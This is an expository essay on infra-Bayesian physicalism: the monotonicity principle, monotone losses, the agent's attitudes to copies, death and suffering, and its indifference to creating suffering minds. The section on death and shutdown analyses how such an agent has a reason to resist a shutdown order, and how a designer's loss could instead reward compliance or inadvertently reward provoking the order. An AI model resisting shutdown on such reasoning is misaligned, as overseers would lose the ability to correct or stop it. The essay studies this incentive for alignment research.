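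Even if each physical state is a complete and correct description of everything that exists, the bridge transform gives the agent a belief that still allows programs to run without leaving a trace in that state. Evidence can't change this, because it follows from the definition of the transform, which applies to every hypothesis. One can accept that physics may have hidden layers and still doubt that an agent should always leave room for every computation in them.

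Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that the two refinement properties conflict with letting a transform declare that a program is not running, because such a transform would sometimes have to take that back when the agent looked more closely. They chose to keep the refinement properties, while the conservative bridge transform of 2025 results from the opposite choice. Neither choice rests on a proof that only one transform is acceptable. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists finding a set of properties that exactly one bridge transform satisfies as an open problem.

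## What happens if the agent is given a loss that breaks the rule?

A designer can give the agent a loss that rises when more computations run. Kosoy and Appel initially allowed the loss to be any function of (*y*, α). They then pointed out that, because the agent's belief is downward closed (it always allows for more computations to run), one might as well require the loss to be monotone. The agent calculates with a loss that breaks the rule as it would with any other, but the forbidden preference has no effect on the result.

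### The nearest monotone loss

Take any loss L. For each pair (*y*, α), consider every set of manifest facts that lies inside α and still contains *y*, and find the highest loss among them:

L-max(*y*, α) = max of L(*y*, α′) over all α′ with *y* ∈ α′ ⊆ α.

This is the highest loss that could result if more computations ran than α requires, while every program's output stayed the same.

L-max is monotone for any L, because enlarging α only adds subsets, so the maximum of L over them cannot fall. It is also never less than L, since α is a subset of itself. It is the smallest monotone function with this property, which is why Kosoy and Appel describe it as the nearest monotone function. If L already obeys the principle, L-max equals L.

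Write B for the agent's belief about the pairs (*y*, α). Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1 says that if B is downward closed, then

B(L) = B(L-max).

Kosoy (2021) proves this in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* by showing that neither side can be larger than the other. The left side cannot be larger because L-max is at least as large as L everywhere, so every measure gives L-max an expected value at least as high as L's.

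For the other direction, let θ be the measure in B that gives L-max its highest expected value. For each pair (*y*, α), let α\* be the subset of α at which L is highest, and move all the weight that θ gives to (*y*, α) onto (*y*, α\*). Every move keeps *y* the same and goes to a set that is no larger, so the new measure also belongs to B. Under the new measure, the expected value of the original loss L is

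Σ θ(*y*, α) L(*y*, α\*) = Σ θ(*y*, α) L-max(*y*, α) = B(L-max).

B therefore contains a measure under which L reaches B(L-max), so B(L) cannot be smaller.

As long as this equality holds for every option, the agent makes the same choices with L as with L-max.

In the earlier example of the red and green rooms, one agent disliked the red room so much that its losses broke two of the four inequalities. The table shows its original losses and the corresponding values of L-max. As before, what runs is treated as a simple list of programs.

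| What the universe runs | L | L-max |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 10 | 13 |
| Red room only | 13 | 13 |
| Green room only | 5 | 8 |
| Both programs | 8 | 8 |

With L-max, the agent no longer dislikes the red room, because adding it doesn't change the loss, whether or not the green room is there. The agent still wants the green room, which lowers the loss by 5 with or without the red room. It behaves as if the red program were always running.

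### A program in three worlds

Suppose a program S returns 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. The agent must press one of three buttons. The first leaves the computer off, so nothing physical depends on S. The second starts a machine whose light comes on with probability 0.2 if S returns 0 and 0.5 if S returns 1. The third makes a screen display S's output.

The total variation distance *d* between the physical results of the two outputs is 0 for the first button, 0.3 for the second and 1 for the third. As in the earlier example of the warning light, the belief allows S not to run with probability at most 1 − *d*. It allows S to run with probability up to 1 in all three worlds, because it is downward closed.

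Suppose two agents have the same belief but opposite preferences. The first has a loss of 1 if S runs and 0 if it doesn't, while the second has a loss of 0 if S runs and 1 if it doesn't.

| Button | *d* | Probability that S runs | Worst-case loss if the agent wants S not to run | Worst-case loss if the agent wants S to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer off | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light | 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
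| Screen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wants S to run presses the third button, which certainly runs it. The agent that wants S not to run is indifferent between all three buttons, even though the first leaves the computer off, because its L-max is 1 everywhere.

Making the agent dislike S more strongly makes no difference. If the loss for running S were a million, all three worst-case losses would be a million. The agent also won't accept even a small extra loss to prevent S from running. Suppose the first button is stiff, so pressing it adds 0.01 to the loss. The agent can care about this effort because it depends only on what the agent's own code returns. The worst-case losses are now 1.01, 1 and 1, so the agent avoids the only button that leaves the computer off.

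A prior that favors simple hypotheses does not reduce the loss, even though it should make it unlikely that a computer is secretly running S while switched off. Suppose the agent gives 99 percent of its prior to an ordinary hypothesis about the first button and 1 percent to a hypothesis on which the button secretly starts S. Even the ordinary hypothesis does not rule out that S runs, so the worst-case loss for that button is 1 under both hypotheses, and the average is also 1.

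### What one would have to give up

The calculation for the three buttons rests on three premises:

1. The loss depends only on what programs output and on which computations run.
2. The agent's belief can establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't.
3. The agent judges each option by its worst case.

Together, these premises imply that the agent cannot base its choices on a wish that S not run. Denying any one of them would let the agent act on that wish, but would also have drawbacks.

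An agent whose loss depended directly on physical states could prefer a blank screen and be certain of getting one, because its belief about the screen doesn't have to allow for any other outcome. But each hypothesis would then need a bridge rule, with the problems described earlier. Kosoy and Appel also worry that a powerful agent in some hypothetical universe could manipulate the learner by arranging the microscopic details there so that a very short rule translates them into a picture of our universe. A learner that favours short hypotheses might then take seriously the idea that the things it values are in that universe. The substitution also changes what the agent wants, because an agent that cared only about the screen would not mind if S ran in the computer's memory while the screen stayed blank.

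One can instead let the agent conclude that a program isn't running. Kosoy and Appel noted in 2021 that one could do this by keeping only the cases in which as little as possible runs, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops such a construction. For the agent that dislikes S, the loss for leaving the computer off would then fall from 1 to 0. However, the refinement properties would no longer hold. Kosoy and Appel expected this to harm the agent's ability to learn "in some way", but they had no theorem showing that it would.

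The outcome would also change if the agent judged each button by the best case among the complete probability distributions in its belief. For the agent that wants S not to run, the losses would be 0, 0.3 and 1, so it would leave the computer off. The agent that wants S to run would get 0 for every button, so it would be indifferent. A best-case rule therefore reverses the restriction, and only preferences against computation affect the choice. Averaging the best and worst cases equally would give 0.5, 0.65 and 1 to the agent that dislikes S, and 0.5, 0.35 and 0 to the agent that wants it, so both could act on their preferences.

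Under such rules, the agent would lose the grower's guarantee that the expected loss is no higher than the calculated figure as long as one of the measures in the belief is correct. The agent also has no grounds for favouring a mild measure over a severe one, because, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains, an ultracontribution doesn't treat any of its measures as more likely than another.

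A best-case rule would also disrupt how the agent supposes things to be true. Supposing removes weight from measures, and every ultracontribution contains the measure with no weight. The lowest expected loss is therefore 0 for every policy, unless one excludes the reduced measures. Excluding them would require a new way to suppose that the agent follows a policy.

The premise about what the agent can rule out has the weakest independent support of the three. There are reasons to care about computations and to prepare for the worst case that don't depend on the monotonicity principle. The one-sided belief comes from the particular definition of the bridge transform, and the main argument for that definition is how beliefs behave under refinement.

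### Does the result survive when the agent considers a policy?

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that it follows the policy and keeps only the pairs (*y*, α) that are consistent with it. If the remaining belief is still downward closed, Proposition 3.1 still applies. Otherwise, moving weight to a smaller α might take that weight out of the remaining belief, and the proof would fail.

Kosoy and Appel give two definitions of consistency with a policy, "naive" and "fair". They do not examine what either definition implies for losses that break the monotonicity principle, so the check that follows is not theirs.

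The naive definition keeps a pair (*y*, α) if, according to *y*, the agent's code returns the policy's action on every possible history of actions and observations. Because this test depends only on *y*, moving weight from (*y*, α) to (*y*, α′) does not change whether that weight is consistent with the policy. The restricted belief is therefore downward closed, and an agent that uses the naive definition cannot act differently with L than with L-max.

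Kosoy and Appel prefer the fair definition because, under the naive one, the agent is responsible for copies of itself with fake memories. For example, if someone ran the agent's code on a history that never happened, the naive definition would include what the code did there. They argue that this makes any guarantee about learning impossible, because an agent can learn only if it trusts its own memory.

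The fair definition checks the policy only on real histories. A history is real, for a given pair (*y*, α), if it meets two conditions:

- At every earlier decision in the history, all members of α agree that the agent's code returns the action the history records.
- The history is compatible with *y*. If it includes the agent's computer reporting a program's output, for example, the report must match the output in *y*.

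Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. Their one result in its favour was that a policy's actions on histories it could never produce do not affect which pairs are consistent with the policy.

When α shrinks, its members agree about more, so more histories can become real. The policy then has to match the agent's code on more histories. A pair can therefore pass the fair test with a large α and fail it with a smaller one, so the restricted belief need not be downward closed.

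Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each 0 or 1, and sees nothing informative between them. It considers the policy "0, then 0". In the computational universe *y*, its code returns 0 at the first decision and 1 at the second. If α is Γ, the first action differs among the members of α, so no history that includes a first decision is real. The fair test then checks only the first action, and the pair (*y*, α) passes. If α is {*y*}, the first action is settled, so the history leading to the second decision is real. The code returns 1 there instead of 0, so the pair fails.

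This causes no difficulty for losses that obey the principle, because as α grows, the fair test becomes easier to pass and the loss can only rise. Kosoy relies on this when she proves that selfish physicalist agents agree with Cartesian agents about ordinary Cartesian hypotheses.

With a loss that breaks the principle, they can work against each other. Let L be 1 if the program for the first decision runs and the agent's code would return 1 after a first 0. In all other cases L is 0. Suppose that nothing physical depends on the agent's code, so its belief allows every pair (*y*, α). The worst-case losses are then:

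| Policy | With L | With L-max |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, then 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the policy "0, then 0", the loss L is 0 in every case that passes the fair test. If the first decision runs, the test also requires the code to return 0 at the second. If the first decision doesn't run, L is 0 by definition. Under "0, then 1", the first decision can run and the code can return 1 at the second, which gives a loss of 1. The agent therefore prefers "0, then 0".

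L-max does not depend on whether the first decision runs, and it is 1 whenever the code would return 1 after a first 0. Under "0, then 0", the pair with α equal to Γ passes the test and has an L-max of 1, so the agent becomes indifferent between the two policies. No other monotone loss would distinguish them in this world either. For each *y*, a monotone loss is highest when α is Γ, and for that α the test checks only the first action, which is 0 under both policies.

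So under the fair definition, the claim that one might as well require a monotone loss has a narrow exception. The loss in the example combines a condition on whether one part of the agent's code runs with a condition on what another part returns, and under the example's hypothesis nothing depends on the agent's decisions.

A loss that simply penalizes running some program still doesn't affect the agent's choice of policy, even if the program is part of the agent's own code. Say the loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 otherwise. As explained earlier, the agent's belief must allow full weight on each of its policies. For any policy, then, the belief contains a complete probability distribution under which the code follows that policy on every history. It also contains a version of this distribution in which α is always {*y*}, so every program runs. This version passes the fair test, because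 the code follows the policy wherever the test might check, and its expected loss is 1. Every policy therefore has a worst-case loss of 1, and the agent is indifferent between them.

A loss about S may also depend on what S returns. Proposition 3.1 still gives the right answer for such a loss if S is independent of the agent's code, which here means that physics settles facts about S separately from facts about the code. The largest sets α that the belief allows then contain every combination of certain outputs of S with certain behaviours of the code. For example, α might combine each of the two outputs of S with every policy that starts with 0.

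We can remove an output of S from such an α without removing any behaviour of the code. The members of α agree about the agent's earlier actions exactly as before, so the same histories are real and the fair test gives the same result. We can therefore move weight to the α at which the loss about S is highest and stay within the restricted belief, as the proof requires.

A downward-closed belief also contains smaller sets, and in some of them the output of S does depend on the behaviour of the code. These sets cannot raise the worst case for L-max, because each lies inside a larger set that has no such dependence, where the fair test is no harder to pass and L-max is no lower.

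The program in the three-button example is independent in this way, because the physical world records which button the agent pressed separately from anything it reveals about S. A detailed simulation of the agent would not be independent, because determining its output could also determine what the agent's own code returns. Under the fair definition, a complicated enough loss about such a simulation might affect the agent's choices in ways that no monotone loss could reproduce.

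## What does the principle imply about death and about copies of the agent?

A loss that breaks the monotonicity principle has almost no effect on what the agent does, so Kosoy and Appel looked for ways to construct losses that obey it. They began with a selfish agent, which cares only about its own actions and observations. Cartesian loss functions already describe such preferences, and the construction turns any of them into a monotone physicalist loss.

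### From a Cartesian loss to a physicalist one

Kosoy and Appel define a destiny as a history of actions and observations that lasts for all the available time. A Cartesian loss gives each destiny *d* a number L(*d*). A Cartesian agent always has exactly one destiny, but a physicalist agent may have none, if something destroys it early, or several, if the universe runs its code on different observations.

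The construction has three steps:

1. Find every history the agent experiences. A history qualifies if, at every decision in it, all members of α agree that the agent's code returns the recorded action. It must also be compatible with *y*, as in the fair definition.
2. Give each experienced history the loss of its worst possible continuation, which is the highest L(*d*) of any destiny that begins with it.
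3. Take the smallest of these numbers.

In symbols, if X is the set of experienced histories,

L-phys(*y*, α) = min over *h* in X of [ max of L(*d*) over all destinies *d* that begin with *h* ].

If the universe doesn't run the agent's code, X is empty and the minimum is undefined. The natural convention is to give this case the highest loss of any destiny.

The agreement in step 1 means that the universe runs the agent's code at every decision in the history.

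Step 2 is necessary because L applies only to complete destinies, and a life may end early. Using the best continuation instead of the worst would make the loss useless, because the agent's first moment would already receive the loss of the best life that could follow it, and step 3 would select that number whatever happened later. With the worst continuation, a longer history can only rule out possible continuations, so its number is never higher than that of any earlier part of the same life. Each life therefore gets the number of its last experienced moment.

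The result is monotone: if *y* stays fixed and α shrinks, it can't increase. The remaining members of α agree about at least as much as before, so every history that the agent experienced under the larger set is still in X, and X may gain new ones. Adding histories to X can't raise the minimum taken over it. This holds for any Cartesian loss L, even one that gives some destinies an enormous loss.

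For example, suppose an agent can live for up to ten days, each of which is good or bad, and its Cartesian loss is 0.1 for every bad day. At the start, the worst continuation is ten bad days, with a loss of 1. Each good day lowers this worst-case loss by 0.1, and each bad day leaves it unchanged. If the agent lives for all ten days and only the second is bad, the physicalist loss is 0.1, the same as the Cartesian loss. If the agent instead dies after the fourth day, it has had one bad day, and the construction treats the six missing days as bad too, so the loss is 0.7.

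### Several copies

Exact duplicates count as one, so "two copies" of an agent here means two lives in which the same code receives different observations. Suppose the first copy has the life just described, with a loss of 0.1, and the second has nine bad days and one good one, with a loss of 0.9. Their lives diverge on the first day, which is good for the first copy and bad for the second.

The table compares the construction with two alternatives. The first averages the losses of the copies that run. The second starts at 2 and, for each copy that runs, subtracts 1 minus that copy's loss. The fortunate copy lowers the total by 0.9 and the unfortunate one lowers it by 0.1.

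| What the universe runs | Smallest loss | Average loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfortunate copy only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Fortunate copy only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Both copies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the agent's overall loss is the smallest loss among its copies, it depends only on the best-off copy. With two copies whose losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the overall loss is 0.1, and it rises to 0.9 only if the better-off copy is removed.

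Averaging the copies' losses violates the monotonicity principle. If the fortunate copy is already running, adding the unfortunate one raises the average loss from 0.1 to 0.5. Using only the worst-off copy's loss also violates the principle, because adding the unfortunate copy then raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.9.

The sum obeys the principle because every copy contributes zero or less. (It starts at 2 only to keep the totals from becoming negative.) Half the sum is 0.5 when both copies run and 0.55 when only the fortunate one does. This half-sum is also an average, but it counts each missing copy as if it had the worst possible life. The ordinary average leaves missing copies out, so removing an unfortunate copy can improve it.

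The choice between the smallest loss and the sum can change what the agent does. Suppose it can give the fortunate copy one more good day or the unfortunate copy seven more. Helping the fortunate copy reduces the smallest loss from 0.1 to 0 and the sum to 0.9. Helping the unfortunate copy leaves the smallest loss at 0.1 but reduces the sum to 0.3. An agent that uses the smallest loss ignores the worse-off copy, but with another monotone loss, such as the sum, it would care about both.

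Kosoy considered the minimum less "extreme" than a sum, but didn't specify in what sense. One plausible reading is that a sum rewards the agent for every additional copy with at least one good day, so the agent always has a reason to make more. With the minimum, a new copy helps only if it is better off than all the others. Checking the two versions against ordinary Cartesian hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. In the worst case under those hypotheses, the universe runs only the one life that actually happens, and both versions then reproduce the Cartesian loss, though the sum differs from it by a constant.

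The principle allows a selfish agent to care about all its copies, as the sum shows, but the selfish losses that Kosoy and Appel constructed describe agents that care only about their best-off copy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* attributes this limit in the original work to monotonicity.

The best-off copy may also be dead. Suppose the fortunate copy dies after four days with a loss of 0.7, while the unfortunate copy lives for all ten days with a loss of 0.9. The smallest loss is then the dead copy's 0.7. One more good day for the survivor would lower its loss to 0.8 but leave the smallest loss unchanged.

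### Death and shutdown

For a selfish agent, death means that its code's further decisions no longer affect the physical world. If the agent would otherwise die after four days, continuing the same life gives it all the experiences of those four days and more. The monotonicity principle therefore implies that continuing can't be worse than dying, however bad the remaining days are. This holds for every monotone selfish loss, whether it uses a minimum, a sum or something else.

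The principle allows some short lives to be better than some long ones. A life with three good days and then death has a loss of 0.7 under the construction, while ten bad days have a loss of 1. The principle doesn't rank these two lives, because they diverge early and neither contains the other. But after three good days, the agent can't prefer death to seven bad days. Both have a loss of 0.7, so it is indifferent, and it would choose to live if it were sure of even one more good day.

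Sleep isn't death in this sense. When Filan asked Kosoy whether general anaesthesia would interrupt the agent's existence, she replied that the continuity is logical, not physical. If the agent wakes and its sequence of actions and observations continues from the same point, nothing is missing from its history. By the same reasoning, switching an AI off and later restarting it with its memory intact is not death. The pause would matter only if the agent missed observations it would otherwise have had.

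Kosoy and Appel point out that the principle "weighs against" getting a selfish agent to shut down. Suppose the ten-day agent receives an order to shut down permanently after three good days and one bad one. Its loss is 0.7 if it complies and at most 0.7 if it resists, and resisting gives a lower loss if any of the remaining days are good. The agent therefore has no reason to comply, and has a reason to resist if it expects even a small chance of a good day. A Cartesian loss that makes later days terrible doesn't help, because the construction treats the days after a shutdown as equally terrible.

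However, the principle allows the agent to comply. It compares outcomes only when programs, including the agent's own code, return the same outputs. Complying and resisting are different outputs, and a selfish loss may depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A designer could assign a loss of 0 to every destiny in which the agent receives the order and complies. The worst continuation after complying would then have a loss of 0, so the agent would comply if it expected any bad days from resisting. This loss is monotone because the construction works for any Cartesian loss.

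Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this possibility. When Kosoy described death as the worst outcome in the comments on their work, she set aside the loss's dependence on outputs, and she thought that including it wouldn't qualitatively change the picture. For shutdown, including it can change the picture, but the loss values must be chosen carefully. If complying had a loss of 0, the agent would also have a motive to provoke the shutdown order.

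### When is another copy worth having?

Creating another copy of a selfish agent can't raise its loss, because the extra histories only add to those it already experiences. Like the claim about death, this holds for every monotone selfish loss. The agent will therefore never give anything up to prevent a copy, even one that would have ten bad days. Whether it would give something up to create a copy depends on the particular loss.

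An agent with access to a powerful computer could create the copy itself. Kosoy and Appel accept that an agent running simulations of itself should expect to experience them. The ten-day agent could therefore simulate its own code through ten good days, which would reduce its loss to 0 under the minimum. The rule against fake memories doesn't exclude this, because the simulation can start at the beginning and run the code at every step. Once the simulation finishes, the agent has no selfish reason to care what happens to the copy outside.

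Other parties may also simulate the agent, for example to predict its choices. Kosoy and Appel suggested that the best-off-copy rule could help with this. If the predictor stops each simulation as soon as it has an answer, the simulated copies die early, so they would not be the best off and would drop out of the calculation. This works only if the surviving agent does well enough, because otherwise a copy that dies early can still have the lowest loss, as in the example with the dead copy.

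Some hypotheses predict so many copies that the agent's choices hardly affect its loss. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, the universe runs the agent's code on every possible sequence of good and bad days. Some copy then has ten good days whatever policy the agent follows, so the loss is always 0. A second, ordinary hypothesis predicts a single life, with a loss of 0.3 under one policy and 0.6 under another. Even if the agent gives 99 percent of its prior to the first hypothesis, its average losses are 0.003 and 0.006, so it still chooses the policy that does better under the ordinary hypothesis.

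Kosoy and Appel see this as an advantage, because a hypothesis on which the agent observes everything is useless for prediction. The agent doesn't have to consider such hypotheses improbable, since they affect all its options about equally. The sum would give a similar result in this example, because every sequence of days occurs under either policy. The minimum gives it under a weaker condition, that one copy does very well under every policy. The agent's choices would still matter, however many copies there were, if the loss depended only on its actions and not on what it observes, but Kosoy and Appel consider such losses contrived.

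### Copies in quantum mechanics

Kosoy told Filan that her physicalist account of quantum mechanics did not involve the multiverse of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs and a different copy of the observer sees each one. The agent prepares for the worst case, and because its loss is monotone, the worst case is a universe that runs as few computations as the quantum probabilities allow. She expected such a universe to contain one copy of the agent, except in unusual experiments where the agent puts itself in the position of Schrödinger's cat.

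*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later found that several copies can arise in a much simpler case, where a very small agent with two possible actions measures a quantum system with two equally likely outcomes. Given its belief, the agent can't be certain that only one outcome has an observer, so the paper describes the framework as a form of many-worlds interpretation. It also suggests that the agent might have only one copy in the limit of many possible actions.

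The same work applies the best-off-copy rule to this measurement. Suppose one outcome is harmless and the other has a loss of 1. In the standard Copenhagen interpretation, where only one outcome occurs, the expected loss is one half. The physicalist loss is lower whatever policy the agent follows, because there is some guaranteed probability that both copies run, and when both run, only the harmless outcome counts. The physicalist agent is "more optimistic" in that it typically gives branches with lower losses more weight than the Copenhagen interpretation does.

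This optimism has a limited effect on the agent's choices. If the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other, then over a long life the lowest loss per step it can achieve approaches the Copenhagen figure. The difference can persist if the first measurement fixes everything that follows, as when one outcome means a loss on every later day. Even then, any policy that is nearly optimal in the long run under one interpretation is nearly optimal under the other. The two interpretations weigh the branches differently, but the agent can no longer change which branch it is in.

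### Gliders and diamonds

The same method works for agents that care about the world instead of their own experiences. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. This cellular automaton is a grid of live or dead cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid.

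In this version, complete histories of the grid take the place of destinies, and the designer gives each one a loss, for example a lower loss for more gliders. The relevant programs take the contents of a patch of cells and return the state of the middle cell some number of steps later. Finite regions of the grid's history take the place of experienced histories. A region qualifies if it meets two conditions:

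- For every cell in the region, the region also includes all the earlier cells that its state depends on. For example, a cell's state depends on a five-by-five square of cells two steps before.
- All members of α agree that the programs return the states recorded in the region, so the universe runs the computations that produce them.

The loss is again the smallest loss among all qualifying regions, where a region's loss is that of the worst complete history containing it. As α shrinks, more regions qualify and none stop qualifying, so the loss is monotone. The agent can lower its loss by building a computer that simulates a grid with gliders.

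Under this definition, the programs depend on what a patch contains but not on where it is. It follows, though Kosoy and Appel don't mention it, that once the universe has run the computations for one glider, a region with a thousand identical gliders spaced far apart also qualifies without further computation. An agent whose loss counts gliders would therefore gain nothing by simulating a second identical one. To give it a reason to continue, the designer would have to reward something that repetition can't produce, such as gliders that interact in new ways.

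Like the paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines them. A theory could define diamond by its chemical properties or by its molecular structure. These definitions may pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in other universes, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as a matter of definition. A theory of physics resembles a cellular automaton whose rule may be incomplete, and the agent can treat the missing parts as Knightian uncertainty. A possible history is real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it, and the best real history determines the loss. Kosoy and Appel left extending this to theories with random physics as an open problem.

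For agents of this kind, the equivalent of death is the destruction of everything they care about, and the equivalent of a copy is a separate world. For example, if an agent values diamonds, the principle implies that it can't prefer a world without diamonds to the same world with more of its history running. It also implies that adding a separate world can't make things worse for the agent.

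## Can such an agent object to suffering, or to a world worse than nothing?

An agent that values only diamonds loses little if it can't regard an extra world as harmful, because no world is bad by its values. But people object to some things a world might contain, above all suffering, and many would give up a lot to prevent it.

Kosoy said that physicalism makes concern for unseen suffering easier to express. She told Filan that she cares about a suffering person even if she doesn't see them. If a suffering person is a computation, a physicalist loss can refer to that computation directly. Filan took this to mean that the agent could want fewer or more such computations. Kosoy answered that there was a "huge caveat", the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can care about these computations but can't want fewer of them.

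### Total destruction and extra worlds

In the comments on the 2021 work, Kosoy described two consequences of the monotonicity principle that she found odd. A monotone agent can't regard any outcome as worse than the destruction of everything, and it can't think that adding another world with no causal contact with ours makes things worse overall.

The first consequence holds because α is all of Γ when the universe runs nothing, and no set of manifest facts is larger. For any given program outputs, the loss is then as high as it can be. Kosoy set aside the loss's dependence on those outputs, but the bridge transform largely justifies this. If the agent's belief allows for a universe that runs nothing, it must also allow for every combination of outputs in that universe, since nothing physical depends on them. The worst case is taken over all these combinations, so an empty universe gets the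 highest loss the function can produce.

The agent's own output is an exception, because the agent supposes a specific output whenever it evaluates a policy. A designer could assign a low loss to pressing a self-destruct button, just as one could reward an agent for complying with a shutdown order. The agent would then want to press the button, which is different from wanting the world to be empty.

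Blowing up the planet tomorrow doesn't remove any computation that has already run, because α has no dates in it and covers everything that physics determines over the whole history of the universe. The worst outcome is therefore a universe in which nothing ever ran, and destruction at a given moment is the worst way for history to continue from there. As with a selfish agent's own death, the agent can't prefer that another person's life of agony end after four days rather than continue through a fifth.

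The second consequence depends on the extra world being causally disconnected. A world that competed with ours for matter and energy could stop some of our programs from running, and the agent might well object to that. A disconnected world can only settle more outputs, so α shrinks or stays the same.

Population ethics has a weaker principle of this kind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes "mere addition" as the existence of extra people who have lives worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. According to the Mere Addition Principle, such an addition doesn't make an outcome worse. Average utilitarians reject even this, because they think an extra life below the average makes things worse. The monotonicity principle drops the condition that the extra lives be worth living, so it implies that adding a disconnected world in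 which everyone is in agony from birth to death can't make things worse.

### A happy life and a suffering life

Suppose program J simulates a happy life from beginning to end, and program S simulates a life so painful that the person would rather never have existed. Each program returns a record of the life it simulates. The agent doesn't know the details of either record, but it knows that whatever they are, the life in J is happy and the life in S is unbearable.

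A humane person might assign the losses in the second column below. The third column gives L-max, the nearest monotone loss. Its value in each row is the highest value of L in that row and all rows that add programs to it.

| What the universe runs | Humane loss L | L-max |
|---|---|---|
| Neither life | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| S only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| J only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both lives | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under L, running S raises the loss by 0.5 and running J lowers it by 0.4, whether or not the other program runs. Under L-max, running J still lowers the loss by 0.4, but running S does not change it. Adding S to an empty world leaves the loss at 1.0, so the agent is indifferent between an empty world and one that contains only suffering. Adding S to a world that contains J leaves the loss at 0.6.

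In one case, the agent's preference is the reverse of the humane one. L ranks "neither" above "both", because the happy life doesn't make up for the suffering one. L-max ranks "both" above "neither", with a loss of 0.6 against 1.0. Given a choice between running both lives and running neither, the agent runs both, creating the suffering life S in order to get the happy life J.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives a harsher version of this choice. The agent can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years, in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Because the agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, it decides as if this same torture were already happening inside quarks, and carrying it out once more adds almost nothing. It doesn't assume that the ice cream already exists, because that would be good news, so it accepts the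 trade.

Making S worse wouldn't change the result, just as a stronger dislike made no difference in the example of the three buttons. Even if S were a digital mind capable of far worse pain than any animal, and running it added a million to the humane loss, J would still lower L-max by 0.4, and the agent would still run S to get it.

The more weight a loss function gives to suffering, the less of that function the agent can act on. Negative utilitarians hold that only reducing suffering matters. In this example, their loss would be 1 if S runs and 0 if it doesn't, which is the same loss that made the agent with the three buttons indifferent between all its options. The same happens on the less extreme view that happiness has some value but no happy life can compensate for a life like S. The losses might then be 0.5 for neither, 0.1 for J alone, and 1.0 whenever S runs. L-max is again 1.0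 in every row, so the agent becomes indifferent to whether J runs as well.

### How the agent can still displace suffering

The principle doesn't apply to a choice between "J only" and "S only", because neither contains the other. The agent may prefer J, and with L-max it does, by 0.6 to 1.0. If a server has room for only one program, the agent will run J, even if it has to cancel S, which was already scheduled there.

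The monotone agent will accept less added loss to replace S with J than a humane agent would. Suppose the effort of switching adds 0.5 to the loss. A humane agent that could act on L itself would compare 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 with 1.0 and make the switch. The monotone agent compares 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 with 1.0 and lets S run. It would accept at most 0.4 of added loss, while the humane agent would accept up to 0.9, because the humane agent counts the end of the suffering as well as the start of the happy life.

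If the server has room for both programs, the agent has no reason to cancel S. It runs J alongside S and gets a loss of 0.6. Cancelling S would leave the loss at 0.6 if it took no effort, and would raise it to 0.61 if the effort added 0.01. The agent also gains nothing by replacing S with a second copy of J, since an exact duplicate doesn't change α. It has a motive to displace S only if that makes room for a happy life that isn't running anywhere else.

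A designer who wants a stronger preference for J could write a monotone loss directly instead of starting from L. For example, the best-world rule that Kosoy and Appel used for gliders would give a loss of 0.1 whenever J runs and 1.0 otherwise. The agent would then accept an added loss of up to 0.9 to replace S with J, as much as the humane agent would. It would still accept no added loss to cancel S on a server with spare capacity.

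### Severe pain, mild pain and no life at all

Most efforts against suffering reduce it without replacing one person with another. Suppose that a drug would turn S into M, the same life with less pain. These are different computations, so the principle allows the agent to prefer M to S. But it also requires S alone to be no worse than nothing. Together, these give

L(M only) < L(S only) ≤ L(neither).

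An agent that strictly prefers mild pain to severe pain must therefore strictly prefer mild pain to no life at all.

This is harmless if the drug makes the life worth living, because M is then much like J, but it is a problem if M is still worse than nothing from the humane point of view. Suppose the humane losses are 0.5 for neither, 0.6 for M only, 1.0 for S only and 1.1 for both. L-max is 1.1 in all four cases, so the agent won't provide the drug if doing so takes any effort.

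The designer can fix this by giving M a lower loss than S, for example 0.8 for M and 1.0 for both S and the empty world. The agent will now provide the drug. It will also make an effort to create people in mild pain where there was nobody before, since each new kind of life may lower the loss. Making the loss depend on what a single program returns has the same result. If one program simulates the life and its output records how bad the pain was, an agent that prevents the program from running must allow for the output with severe pain, just as it had to for the defeat in a chess match that never took place.

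The same choice arises for whole worlds if the agent treats a society as one large computation. A monotone agent can prefer a free society to a tyranny, but it can prefer a mild tyranny to a brutal one only if it also prefers the mild tyranny to an empty planet. Someone who thinks that both tyrannies are worse than an empty planet, and that the brutal one is much worse, has a consistent ranking that no monotone loss reproduces. A designer must either rank the two tyrannies equally, and no worse than an empty planet, or rank the brutal one lower and count at least the milder one as better than an empty planet.

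### Minds simulated inside the agent

A powerful reasoner might harm minds just by thinking about them. To predict how a prisoner would respond to torture, for example, it might simulate the prisoner in enough detail that the simulation itself suffers. Writers on AI safety call such harm "mindcrime". A Cartesian agent could overlook it, because the agent's loss depends only on actions and observations, and a mind simulated in its memory is neither.

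According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, physicalist agents handle this problem by default. Two claims support that conclusion. The first is that where a computation runs doesn't matter in itself, so a person counts the same in a human brain, on a supercomputer under Siberia or in the agent's own memory. This holds in both the original theory and the reformulated one.

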